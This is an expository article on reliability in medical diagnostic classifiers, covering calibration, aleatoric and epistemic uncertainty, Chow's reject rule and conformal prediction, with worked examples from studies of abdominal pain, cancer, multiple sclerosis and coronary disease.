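# Reliable classification and confidence measures for medical diagnosis

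## What it means for a diagnostic classifier to be reliable

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes a patient's data, such as age, symptoms, blood results or a scan, and returns a diagnosis, usually with a probability attached. Developers build one by fitting a statistical model to data from earlier patients whose diagnoses doctors have established. Most classifiers return a diagnosis for every case they receive, including cases unlike any in their training data. A reliable classifier would also give users some way of telling which diagnoses to act on.

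Suppose a man and a woman arrive at a hospital with chest pain, and the classifier gives both a 50% probability of heart disease. The man is 61 and has a common pattern of symptoms. The training data include two hundred patients much like him, of whom a hundred had the disease. The woman is 34 and has a rare combination of findings. Only two patients in the data resemble her, one of whom had the disease. One more patient like her would move her estimate to 33% or 67%, while one more like him would move his by a quarter of a percentage point. The exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying frequency is about 43% to 57% for him and about 1% to 99% for her.

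The man's doctor can treat the 50% as a fact about people with his findings. More records of the same kind will not change it. If even odds are a poor basis for treatment, the doctor needs a measurement the classifier lacked, such as a scan of the coronary arteries. The woman's 50% carries almost no information, so her doctor would do better to ignore it and look for a larger group of comparable patients, or for a specialist who has treated some.

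### What the probability means

For a patient with recorded features x, the classifier estimates p(disease | x), the share of all patients with those features who have the disease. A threshold turns this estimate into a diagnosis. Researchers judge such estimates by their discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the tendency of patients with the disease to receive higher estimates than patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the patients who receive an estimate of 80% should have the disease.

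A model can discriminate well between patients and still be poorly calibrated. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. Their AUCs in two million patients were nearly the same (0.771 and 0.776), but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

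There are degrees of calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four:

- Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall rate of disease.
- Weak calibration requires in addition that the risks be neither too extreme nor too timid on average. Statisticians check this with an intercept, which should be 0, and a slope, which should be 1.
- Moderate calibration is the property in the 80% example, and it has to hold at every level of risk.
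- Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to match the observed frequency for every possible combination of features. They call this goal "utopic".

A result at any of these levels holds for the place where it was measured and may not hold elsewhere. Researchers developed one model for obstructive coronary artery disease on data from 5,677 patients with stable chest pain at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63, so it overestimated risk and spread its estimates too widely. Calibration improved after researchers re-estimated the coefficients on the Innsbruck patients.

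According to *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, moderate calibration guarantees that decisions based on a model are not harmful. That guarantee applies to patients on average. Suppose the classifier has no record of smoking, and 100 of the 200 men in the example smoke. If 80 of the smokers and 20 of the non-smokers have heart disease, the 50% estimate is perfectly calibrated for the 200 men together, but too low for the smokers and too high for the non-smokers. A program that gave every patient the hospital's average rate of disease would also pass the calibration test, although it could not distinguish between patients.

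Recording smoking would help, but it would not give the man's own true risk, because he also belongs to groups defined by his diet, genes and postcode, each with its own frequency. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues conclude from this that truly individual risks do not exist (*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, 2025).

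### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains, given the recorded features, however many patients the model learns from. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data or better assumptions could reduce. The uncertainty in the man's 50% is almost entirely aleatoric, while the woman's is largely epistemic, because two cases are too few to show whether patients like her have the disease nearly always, nearly never or half the time.

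Aleatoric uncertainty depends on which features are recorded. Once the hospital records whether the man smokes, his odds move from even to four to one for or against, which removes some of that uncertainty. But each group of comparable patients is now smaller, so there is less evidence for each estimated probability.

*Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) measures the precision of a prediction by how many patients exactly like the new one a doctor would have to observe to know the average outcome equally precisely. In ordinary linear regression, the average outcome of n such patients has variance σ²/n, while the model's prediction has variance σ²·xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X is the table of training patients' features, x is the new patient's row and σ² is the variance of the outcome around its expected value. Setting the two equal gives n = 1/(xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x). The paper's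 example uses 1,214 patients with heart attacks, of whom 28 arrived in shock. In a linear model with age and shock as features, the patients in shock had effective sample sizes between 25.2 and 28.0, so telling one of them that the prediction is based on 1,214 patients would be true but rather misleading. In a logistic model, adding shock to age slightly raised the effective sample size for most patients and sharply reduced it for those in shock.

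The measure assumes that the model is correct. Much epistemic uncertainty comes from doubt about that assumption, and larger samples do little to reduce it. Barreñada and colleagues tested this on the diagnosis of ovarian cancer. They defined 594 ways to build a model, varying the type of algorithm, the definition of tumour size, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training patients (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They trained each version on 100 random samples and applied all 59,400 resulting models to the same 100 patients.

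When only the random training sample changed, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When the modelling choices and hospitals also changed, the average span with 10,000 patients was still 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99. With a 10% risk threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models classified a given patient differently from the majority. The mean AUC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 throughout. The larger training sets were synthetic, generated from 1,022 real patients, and the spread depends on which 594 model versions are compared. Barreñada and colleagues think their choices understate it. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* reports the same pattern for cardiovascular risk in English primary care. The instability there did not show up in conventional population-level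 measures, and extrapolation to all of England suggested that the choice of model could misclassify 3.8 million patients as needing statins.

Whether doctors and patients should see this second kind of uncertainty is disputed. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that models should report it. They compare two versions of a model that predicts death after a heart attack, one fitted to 40,830 patients and the other to 500. For one individual, the version fitted to 500 patients gave a risk of 24% with an interval from about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to guide treatment. Critics reply that a risk estimate already expresses uncertainty, that an interval around it is hard to explain, and that it may make patients anxious. Riley and colleagues accept some of these objections and do not want intervals shown to every patient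 by default.

### Chow's rule for abstaining

A system abstains when it gives no diagnosis for a case, whatever happens to the case next. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), a paper on pattern recognition in general, gives the classical rule for when to abstain. The system uses the class probabilities to calculate the expected loss of each available action, including abstaining, which has a fixed loss, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If all errors have the same loss, the rule reduces to a single threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) states that the system should abstain when the largest class probability is below 1 − λ, where λ is the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. If λ is 0.1, the system gives a diagnosis only when it assigns that diagnosis a probability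 of at least 90%.

Errors in medicine are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a missed case of heart disease has a loss of 20, a false alarm 1 and a referral to a cardiologist 0.5. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 20p for ruling the disease out, 1 − p for diagnosing it and 0.5 for referring the patient.

| Probability of disease | Rule out (20p) | Diagnose (1 − p) | Refer | Cheapest |
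|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 10% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 50% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Diagnose or refer |
| 80% | 16 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

Suppose a missed case has a loss of 20, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.5, and let p be the probability of disease. Ruling out has a lower expected loss than referring when 20p < 0.5, or p is below 2.5%. Diagnosing has a lower expected loss than referring when 1 − p < 0.5, or p is above 50%. Between the two thresholds, the system refers. Without the option to refer, it would switch from ruling out to diagnosing at p = 1/21, or about 4.8%, where either answer has an expected loss of about 0.95. A referral with a greater loss than that would never be worth making. Someone has to judge how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, because the data don't determine the losses, and a different judgment would move the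 thresholds.

The man and the woman with chest pain both have estimated probabilities exactly at the upper threshold, where diagnosing and referring have the same expected loss. However the hospital breaks the tie, the rule treats them alike, because it uses only the probability, regardless of whether that was estimated from two past patients or two hundred.

This is defensible because expected cost is linear in p. Even if the woman's true frequency could be anything from 1% to 99%, the expected cost of each action depends only on the average of those possibilities, not on their spread. A doctor who must choose now from these three actions, with these fixed costs, therefore does not need to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

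The defence fails once the doctor can gather more information. Suppose the woman's true frequency is either 1% or 99%, with equal chances, and that searching a large national registry would reveal which, at a loss of 0.1. At 1% the doctor would rule the disease out, with an expected loss of 0.2; at 99% the doctor would diagnose it, with an expected loss of 0.01. The average is 0.105, or 0.205 including the search, compared with 0.5 for acting on the 50% alone. For the man, the registry would only confirm what two hundred patients had already shown, so the search would add 0.1 to the loss without any benefit. A coronary scan could help either of them, because it adds a feature rather than more patients. The source of the uncertainty therefore affects which further step is worth taking, but this does not mean that only epistemic uncertainty justifies one.

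The rule also needs the right value of p, and limited data can make the estimate of p wrong too. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in its coefficients gives 4.7%, so he would no longer choose the biopsy. More generally, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The paper tests this on remote-sensing images, but its argument does not depend on that application.

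To defer is to abstain and pass the case to a clinician, who decides. Much of the literature does not distinguish abstaining from deferring. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), for instance, justify a reject option for tumour diagnosis by saying that a reliable answer requires scientific expertise, which assumes that an expert is available. The loss of 0.5 in the example likewise assumes that a cardiologist sees the patient. If the system abstains at a probability of 40% and nobody reviews the case, the patient is in the same position as one wrongly cleared by the system, and the expected loss is 8. The constant 0.5 also does not show the cardiologist's own mistakes, which more recent rules for deferring estimate case by case.

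### Scoring a system that abstains

A system that abstains has an acceptance rate, the share of cases it answers, and an accuracy on those cases. Neither figure is informative alone, because a system can reach almost any accuracy by answering only a few obvious cases. The accuracy-rejection curve combines them. To draw it, an evaluator ranks the test cases by the system's confidence, removes them step by step starting with the lowest, and plots accuracy on the remaining cases against the share removed. With no cases removed, the curve shows ordinary accuracy. It stays roughly flat if the confidence scores contain no information about errors. A steep early rise means that the errors were concentrated among the cases the system was least sure of.

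If a classifier's probabilities are exact, one can calculate its curve of error rate against abstention rate without knowing the true diagnoses. If the system loosens its rule and answers a hundred more cases, each with a 10% to 11% risk of error, it adds about 10 or 11 errors. Summing such steps gives the error rate from the abstention rates alone, a relation that Chow established for the optimal rule. With real classifiers, the calculated and measured curves can differ, and the measured curve is the better guide. However, it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a model with exact probabilities doubled the odds it gave each of its answers, its measured curve would stay the same, but the model would be badly overconfident.

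The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists other scores. One compares the share of wrong answers among the rejected cases with the share among all cases. Another counts a case as a success if the system accepted it and was right, or rejected it and would have been wrong. This second score can be used to compare systems with different acceptance rates, but like plain accuracy, it treats a missed heart attack and a false alarm as equally bad.

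That is a serious defect when the disease is rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, a program that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate but useless. System A refers 100 of these patients and calls the other 900 healthy, though five of the 900 are ill. Its accuracy on accepted cases is 99.4%, but it has identified no one as ill. System B also refers 100 patients, then misses one case and raises 30 false alarms among the other 900, for an accuracy of 96.6%. The accuracy-rejection curve ranks A above B at this acceptance rate, but under the error penalties used earlier, A's errors total 100 and B's total 50. Abstention can make the problem worse because the ill patients are often the difficult ones to classify. As the system rejects them, the accepted group becomes healthier and "healthy" becomes a safer guess. An evaluation therefore needs to report at least how many ill patients were in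 the accepted group and how many of those the system missed.

### Four properties that people confuse

A diagnostic system can have any one of four properties without the others: calibrated probabilities, a guaranteed error rate, a way to detect unfamiliar patients, and a rule for deferring. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025), a set of design principles for medical AI, distinguishes calibration, uncertainty and robustness more carefully than many papers do, and treats each as something to build and test separately.

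Calibration concerns groups of patients who receive the same predicted probability, and it does not limit how often a model is wrong. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that gives every patient a 50% probability of disease will be wrong half the time if it has to diagnose each one.

Conformal prediction compares each new patient with earlier ones and produces a set of possible diagnoses. It guarantees that, say, only 5% of the sets will omit the true diagnosis, provided that new patients come from the same source as the earlier ones. Users easily misread this figure as the error rate among sets that contain a single diagnosis. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and 60% of patients receive a set with one of them while 40% receive a set with both. A set with both cannot be wrong, so all the errors occur among the 60%, and their error rate is 5/60, or 8.3%. Hallberg Szabadváry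 and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several conflicting formulas for this rate, none of them quite correct for the setting in which it was applied. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so errors may be concentrated among people like the 34-year-old woman.

Detecting unfamiliar patients is a separate task. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right answer in a region of the data, from novelty rejection, where the patient is too unlike the training examples. This distinction differs from the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because they count errors from an unsuitable type of model as ambiguity even though better assumptions would remove them. Most common classifiers, including logistic regression and standard neural networks, learn only how the diagnosis depends on the features, not which combinations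 of features are common, so they can signal ambiguity but not novelty. For a patient far outside its training data, a logistic model may return a probability close to 0 or 100%, and even the effective sample size of Thomassen and colleagues grows without limit there. A separate detector can catch such a patient, but it cannot determine whether the diagnosis is wrong, and it may flag a patient because of a new scanner that does not affect the diagnosis.

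A rule for deferring needs information that none of the other three supplies, namely how well the clinician would diagnose the same patient. Bakumenko and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty signals when a model should abstain, but whether abstaining helps the woman with chest pain also depends on her cardiologist's experience. If the cardiologist has treated forty patients like her, deferring will probably improve her diagnosis. If the cardiologist has never seen one either, the hospital pays for a referral that may produce a diagnosis no better than the model's.

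## Conformal prediction and the confidence measures of Lambrou et al.

Conformal prediction adds an error guarantee to an existing classifier. The user chooses a confidence level, say 95%, and the system returns a prediction set containing every diagnosis it cannot exclude at that level. Coverage, the share of these sets that contain the true diagnosis, should be at least 95%. If a system abstains unless the set contains exactly one diagnosis, its acceptance rate is the share of patients with single-diagnosis sets.

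### The algorithm

The method needs a nonconformity score, a number saying how unusual a patient is for a proposed diagnosis, compared with earlier patients. Most classifiers can supply one. If a classifier returns probabilities, the score can be minus the probability of the proposed diagnosis, so that an unlikely diagnosis gets a high score. Lamprou (2016), in *Reliable Confidence Measures and Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Outputs in Classification Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis, describes the steps for a new patient:

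1. Propose one of the possible diagnoses, and add the new patient to the training data as if doctors had confirmed it.
2. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.
3. Compute the nonconformity score of every patient, including the new one.
4. Compute the p-value of the proposed diagnosis, which is the share of patients, the new one included, whose score is at least as high as the new patient's.
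5. Repeat the first four steps for each of the other diagnoses.
6. Put into the prediction set every diagnosis whose p-value is above the significance level ε, which is one minus the confidence level.

With n earlier patients and scores a₁, …, aₙ₊₁, where the last belongs to the new patient, the p-value of diagnosis Y is

p(Y) = #{i = 1, …, n + 1 : aᵢ ≥ aₙ₊₁} / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 99 earlier patients and two possible answers, "heart disease" and "healthy". With "heart disease" as the proposed answer, 30 of the 99 have a score at least as high as the new patient's, so the p-value is 31/100. With "healthy", only two have a score that high, so the p-value is 3/100. The set therefore contains only "heart disease" at the 95% level (ε = 0.05), but both answers at the 98% level (ε = 0.02).

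Sometimes no diagnosis has a p-value above ε, which leaves the prediction set empty. Lambrou et al. avoid this by always including the diagnosis with the largest p-value. This cannot add errors, because an empty set never contains the true diagnosis.

### Why the guarantee holds

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set omits the true diagnosis with probability at most ε if the patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the earlier patients and the new one is equally likely. Patients are exchangeable if they are drawn independently from one unchanging population (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.).

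A set omits the true diagnosis only if that diagnosis has a p-value of ε or less, so the proof only has to consider the round in which the system proposes that diagnosis. In that round the enlarged data contain n + 1 correctly labelled patients, and nothing distinguishes the new one except that she came last. Her score is therefore equally likely to take any rank. With 99 earlier patients, her p-value is 0.05 or less only if she is among the five most unusual of the hundred, which has a 5% chance of happening. Ties between scores can only raise her p-value, which makes omissions rarer.

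The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor. If the scores were random numbers, for example, every diagnosis, true or false, would have about a 95% chance of entering the set. A better classifier mostly produces smaller sets. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* compares three models that distinguish two types of lung cancer. All three reached the required coverage, but at the 95% level one gave a single answer for 41,570 (31.4%) more image tiles than another.

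### Nine causes of abdominal pain

Retraining for every proposed diagnosis takes a lot of computation. Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk (2009), in *Confidence Predictions for the Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, used a neural network to assign patients to one of nine diagnostic groups. With 2,000 test patients, the original algorithm would have had to train the network 18,000 times. They instead used inductive conformal prediction, which trains it once. They set some patients aside as a calibration set, trained the network on the rest, and compared each new patient only with the calibration set. If k of the q calibration patients have scores at least as high as the new patient's, the p-value is (k + 1)/(q + 1). The proof still holds because neither the calibration patients nor the new patient were used to train the network, so their scores are still exchangeable.

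Papadopoulos and colleagues used 6,387 hospital records, each describing 33 symptoms. They kept 2,000 records for testing and used 299 of the remaining 4,387 for calibration. Their simplest score for a diagnosis was the network's highest output for any other diagnosis minus its output for that one. If the network gave 0.6 to appendicitis, 0.3 to renal colic and less to everything else, appendicitis would score −0.3 and renal colic 0.3. The results are averages over 100 training runs.

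| Confidence level | One diagnosis | More than one | Sets without the true diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23.8% | 76.2% | 0.95% |
| 95% | 46.6% | 53.4% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 82.2% | 17.8% | 16.9% |

Errors stayed below the limit at every level. Giving up 299 training records barely reduced accuracy. The network's single best guess was right for 75.7% of patients, compared with 75.9% when it trained on all the records. The hospital physicians' preliminary diagnoses were right for 76%. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider 95% coverage, with more than one diagnosis for only about half the patients, a good result for such a difficult task. They did not report how many diagnoses the larger sets contained. The result's value to a doctor depends on that number, because a set of two can guide the next test but a set of seven hardly narrows down the diagnosis.

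The same study also defines an output that gives a single diagnosis, the one with the largest p-value, along with its credibility and confidence. Credibility is that largest p-value. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, which is the highest confidence level at which the prediction set would still contain only one diagnosis. In the heart disease example above, the output would be heart disease with 97% confidence and 31% credibility.

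### Fuzzy rules for two cancers

*Reliable Confidence Measures for Medical Diagnosis With Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lambrou, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2011) applies conformal prediction to the diagnosis of breast and ovarian cancer, using a classifier made of rules that a doctor can read. Lambrou also wrote the 2016 thesis, where his name is spelled with a p. It describes the method in detail, and the numbers below come from its tables.

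The rules are fuzzy, meaning a measurement can belong partly to one category and partly to another. Lamprou rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1 and covered that range with five overlapping categories: small, small-medium, medium, medium-large and large. A value of 0.2 belongs to "small" with degree 0.2 and to "small-medium" with degree 0.8.

Each rule lists the permitted categories for each measurement. Suppose a rule requires the first measurement to be small or small-medium and the second to be medium-large. A patient with values of 0.2 and 0.7 meets the first condition with degree 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and the second with degree 0.8. Both conditions must hold, so the patient matches the rule with the lower of the two degrees, 0.8. If a diagnosis has several rules, the best match counts.

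A genetic algorithm finds the rules by imitating natural selection. It encodes each candidate set of rules as a string of bits, one for each category of each measurement, and starts with a random population of these strings. In each generation it tests how well every candidate separates patients who have the diagnosis from those who do not, then recombines the better candidates and occasionally flips a bit. For breast cancer, Lambrou et al. ran one version for 100 generations with 100 candidates and up to four rules per candidate. Each diagnosis has its own population, and the classifier uses the best candidate from each.

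The nonconformity score compares how well the patient matches the two sets of rules. With two diagnoses it is

a = w(other diagnosis) − γ · w(proposed diagnosis),

where w is the degree of match, weighted by how reliably the rule picked out the right patients in training, and γ is a constant that Lamprou set to 1.25 for the breast cancer tests. A patient who matches the benign rules at 0.8 and the malignant rules at 0.1 has a score of −0.9 as a benign case and 0.675 as a malignant one.

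The breast cancer data, from the University of Wisconsin Hospital, contain 683 complete cases, each with nine features of cells drawn from a lump with a needle. The ovarian data contain 237 blood samples, 67 of them from cancer patients, with 13 protein measurements that a selection program chose from 109. Lambrou et al. tested each case with a model built on the nine tenths of the data that excluded it. The rules classified 97.2% of the breast cases and 95.8% of the ovarian cases correctly. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin, reached 96.8% and 95.4%.

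Lambrou et al. then added conformal prediction to both classifiers. One version of the genetic algorithm ran for a fixed number of generations, and the other stopped when the rules no longer improved.

| Data and method | Single answers at 99% | Errors at 99% | Single answers at 95% | Errors at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, rules, fixed run | 84.9% | 1.0% | 99.1% | 4.2% |
| Breast, rules, automatic stop | 86.2% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 4.2% |
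| Breast, support vector machine | 91.9% | 0.8% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Ovarian, rules, fixed run | 52.3% | 0.8% | 96.9% | 5.0% |
| Ovarian, rules, automatic stop | 77.0% | 0.4% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| Ovarian, support vector machine | 74.6% | 0.7% | 98.3% | 4.6% |

Errors stayed within the limit in all of these tests, as the theory predicts, but the acceptance rate varied much more. On the ovarian data at the 99% level, automatic stopping raised it from 52.3% to 77.0%, because the longer run had fitted the rules too closely to the training patients. The support vector machine answered more of the breast cases than either version of the rules, so the rules' main advantage is that they are readable. In one run, the program called a lump benign if clump thickness and bare nuclei were at most medium, cell size uniformity was at most small-medium, and marginal adhesion and bland chromatin were not large.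 A doctor can check that against what pathologists know. But the algorithm evolves new rules for each proposed diagnosis of each patient, so no single set of rules produces a given answer.

The figures warrant some caution. An error rate of 0.8% on 237 cases means errors on two patients. Lambrou et al. chose γ and other settings by trial, and appear to have selected the 13 protein measurements before dividing the data. If the test cases influenced those choices, the results would make the method look better than it is.

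The error columns are also odd. The support vector machine gave a single answer for every breast case at both the 95% and 90% levels, yet its errors rose from 4.5% to 9.8%. If each set had contained only the diagnosis with the largest p-value, the sets and the errors would have been the same at both levels. The column probably counts a case as an error whenever the true diagnosis had a p-value of ε or less, even if the extra rule of Lambrou et al. put that diagnosis back into the set. If so, the reported errors are upper bounds.

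### A missed ovarian cancer

One of the ovarian cancer patients received a p-value of 0.0655 for "healthy" and 0.0419 for "malignant". At the 95% level, ε is 0.05, so the prediction set contained only "healthy", which was wrong. This prediction had a confidence of 95.8% and a credibility of 6.6%. At the 96% level, the set would have contained both diagnoses.

Another cancer patient in the same table had p-values of 0.0337 for "healthy" and 1.0000 for "malignant". The system diagnosed her correctly, with 96.6% confidence and 100% credibility. A doctor could not have told from the confidence values alone which of the two diagnoses to doubt.

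Low credibility is a warning because it is rare among exchangeable patients. The true diagnosis has a p-value of 0.0655 or less for at most 6.55% of them. Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is never smaller than the p-value of the true diagnosis, and at most 6.55% of patients have a credibility this low. Lamprou suggests that such a case needs further examination before a final diagnosis. A system that abstained whenever credibility was below 10% would have abstained for this patient, and this rule would have made it abstain for at most a tenth of all patients.

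### What confidence and credibility measure

These two numbers resemble the two kinds of uncertainty but do not necessarily match them. Low confidence means that at least two diagnoses are plausible, which resembles aleatoric uncertainty. Low credibility means that no diagnosis fits, which resembles epistemic uncertainty, as if the training data included no such patient.

The man and the woman with chest pain show why this fails. The classifier gives both a 50% probability of heart disease, based on two hundred similar patients for him and two for her. The score from the abdominal-pain study, which is the highest output for another diagnosis minus the output for the proposed one, is zero for both patients under both diagnoses. If 59 of 999 calibration patients have a score of zero or more, all four p-values are 60/1,000, and both patients get a diagnosis with 94% confidence and 6% credibility.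 The confidence is 94% even though the classifier gives each diagnosis a probability of only 50%. The credibility is low even for the man, whose findings are familiar, because most other patients were easier to classify.

The score used by Lambrou et al. has the same ambiguity. Ignoring the weighting for reliability, a typical patient matches one set of rules fully and the other not at all, and scores −1.25 under the right diagnosis. A patient who matches neither set scores 0 under both diagnoses, and one who matches both fully scores −0.25 under both. Both of these patients would look unusual under either diagnosis. The p-values of the missed cancer therefore do not show whether the blood sample resembled neither group or both.

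A different score can make credibility more informative. Lamprou mentions one that adds up the distances to the nearest earlier patients with the proposed diagnosis. The man is close to many patients with heart disease and many without, so he would have high credibility and low confidence. The woman is far from nearly everyone, so she would have low credibility. But Lamprou prefers a version that divides this sum by the corresponding sum for the nearest patients with other diagnoses, because it yields smaller sets. That ratio is near 1 for both the man and the woman, so it again fails to distinguish them.

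Even with the plain distances, credibility measures how rare a patient is, and rarity does not decline as data accumulate. A patient among the most unusual 1% of a thousand will probably still be among the most unusual 1% of a million. But the million may include thousands of people like her, in which case most of the epistemic uncertainty about her diagnosis will be gone.

Confidence mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. With nine earlier patients, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, so confidence cannot exceed 90% however clear the case is. More data would raise it, so that part of the doubt is epistemic. The doubt was also epistemic in the ovarian cases that the system could answer at the 99% level only after Lambrou et al. changed the stopping rule. But if two diseases produce identical test results, no amount of data will raise confidence to a useful level. The confidence value can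 be the same in both situations, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether to look for more patients or order another test.

### An average over all patients

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so the error rate among single answers can exceed the chosen limit. In the breast cancer test at the 99% level, the fixed-run rules had 1.0% errors and 84.9% single answers, so at most 1.0/84.9, or about 1.2%, of the single answers were wrong. The difference is small because most patients got a single answer. In the abdominal-pain study at the 95% level, up to 4.1/46.6, or 8.8%, of the single answers could be wrong if all the errors fell on patients who got one.

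Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an extreme example in which 90% of patients receive a set with both diagnoses and the other 10% receive a single wrong one. Coverage is the promised 90%, but every single-diagnosis set is wrong. They criticise published studies that use single-diagnosis sets to raise accuracy. Such sets are usually more accurate than the rest, as they were in the paper's own tests on skin images, but Mehrtens et al. attribute this to the classifier's ranking of cases by certainty. For users who want reliable single answers, they recommend choosing a probability threshold on calibration data so that accuracy above it exceeds a target with high probability. This also requires enough data, because the accuracy one can guarantee falls again when a strict threshold leaves few calibration cases above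 it.

Coverage is also averaged over diseases. Of the 2,000 test patients with abdominal pain, 31 had pancreatitis. A system could leave pancreatitis out of the prediction sets for all 31 and add less than 1.6 percentage points to its error rate, well within the 5% allowed. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they applied conformal prediction to photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target only because coverage of ordinary moles was high enough to make up for below-target coverage of every other condition, including melanoma.

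### Calibrating each disease separately

The usual remedy is class-conditional conformal prediction, a form of Mondrian conformal prediction. When the system proposes pancreatitis, it compares the new patient only with earlier patients who had pancreatitis. The p-value is the number of these earlier patients whose score is at least as high as the new patient's, plus one, divided by their total number plus one. The earlier proof then applies within each disease, so at most 5% of patients with pancreatitis get a set that omits it. Developers can do the same for age groups or skin types. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025), the guarantee holds for each group as long as the groups do not overlap.

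This might have caught the missed ovarian cancer. The patient's p-value of 0.0419 for "malignant" corresponds to about nine patients, herself included, out of roughly 214. When forced to give one answer, the rules made ten errors on the ovarian data, all of them cancers classified as healthy, so the nine were probably mostly cancer patients. If all nine were, her p-value among the 60 or so cancers in the training data would be about 9/61, or 15%, and "malignant" would have stayed in her set at the 95% level.

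This approach requires many more patients with each disease. With k earlier patients in a group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1). If k is 18, that is 5.3%, and the system can never exclude the diagnosis at the 95% level. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions for Alzheimer's disease, therefore gives 19 as the minimum group size at that level. A random sample of 299 abdominal-pain records would contain about four cases of pancreatitis, six of perforated ulcer and seven of diverticulitis, so all three diagnoses would appear in every patient's prediction set. Papadopoulos and colleagues would have had to set aside about 1,300 records, almost a third of their training data, to expect 19 cases of pancreatitis. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a hospital with that much data on rare conditions might do better to use it to improve the classifier.

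### Multiple sclerosis and coronary disease

The largest of the recent medical studies, *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* (Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues, 2025), used data from the Swedish multiple sclerosis registry. Most patients begin with a relapsing form, and many later develop a progressive form that responds poorly to treatment. Neurologists usually recognise the change in retrospect, about three years late on average. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to tell the two forms apart at each hospital visit. They calibrated it on 720 patients and tested it on 3,595 others, who had made 28,323 visits.

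At the 93% confidence level, the system named only the wrong form at 7.3% of visits and both forms at 0.5%. At the 99% level, it named only the wrong form at 1.3% of visits and both forms at 17.7%. Error rates at this level were similar for relapsing visits (1.5%) and progressive ones (1.0%). However, the system named both forms at a third of visits by progressive patients, the group it was meant to find, compared with an eighth of visits by relapsing patients.

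Errors also clustered in individual patients. At the 93% level, 118 patients, 3.3% of the test group, accounted for 57% of the visits at which the system wrongly reported progressive disease. The 93% guarantee applies to all visits taken together, so it gave these patients little protection. For 83% of the 118, the system reported progression before the registry recorded it, and the researchers suggest that the system may have been right and the clinical diagnosis late. No test can settle this, because the diagnosis depends on a neurologist's judgment. Repeated visits by one patient are also not independent, so the 5,771 calibration visits from 720 patients carry less information than the same number of independent visits would.

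Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, predicted coronary artery disease using data from only 297 patients, 60 of whom formed the test set. Because a single small calibration set gives unstable results, they repeated the random division into training and calibration patients 15 times, which gave 15 prediction sets for each test patient, and kept each diagnosis that appeared in most of them. This voting weakens the guarantee, because if each set has a 10% chance of omitting the true diagnosis, most of the sets could omit it for up to 20% of patients. In practice, 58 of the 60 final sets contained the true diagnosis. Both errors were among the 41 sets with a single diagnosis, an error rate of 4.9% for that group.

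Lin and colleagues also report coverage by disease status, averaged over repeated runs. At the 85% level, it was 92.7% for people without coronary disease and 83.6% for people with it. They see no serious imbalance in this, but coverage was below the target for the patients who needed the diagnosis.

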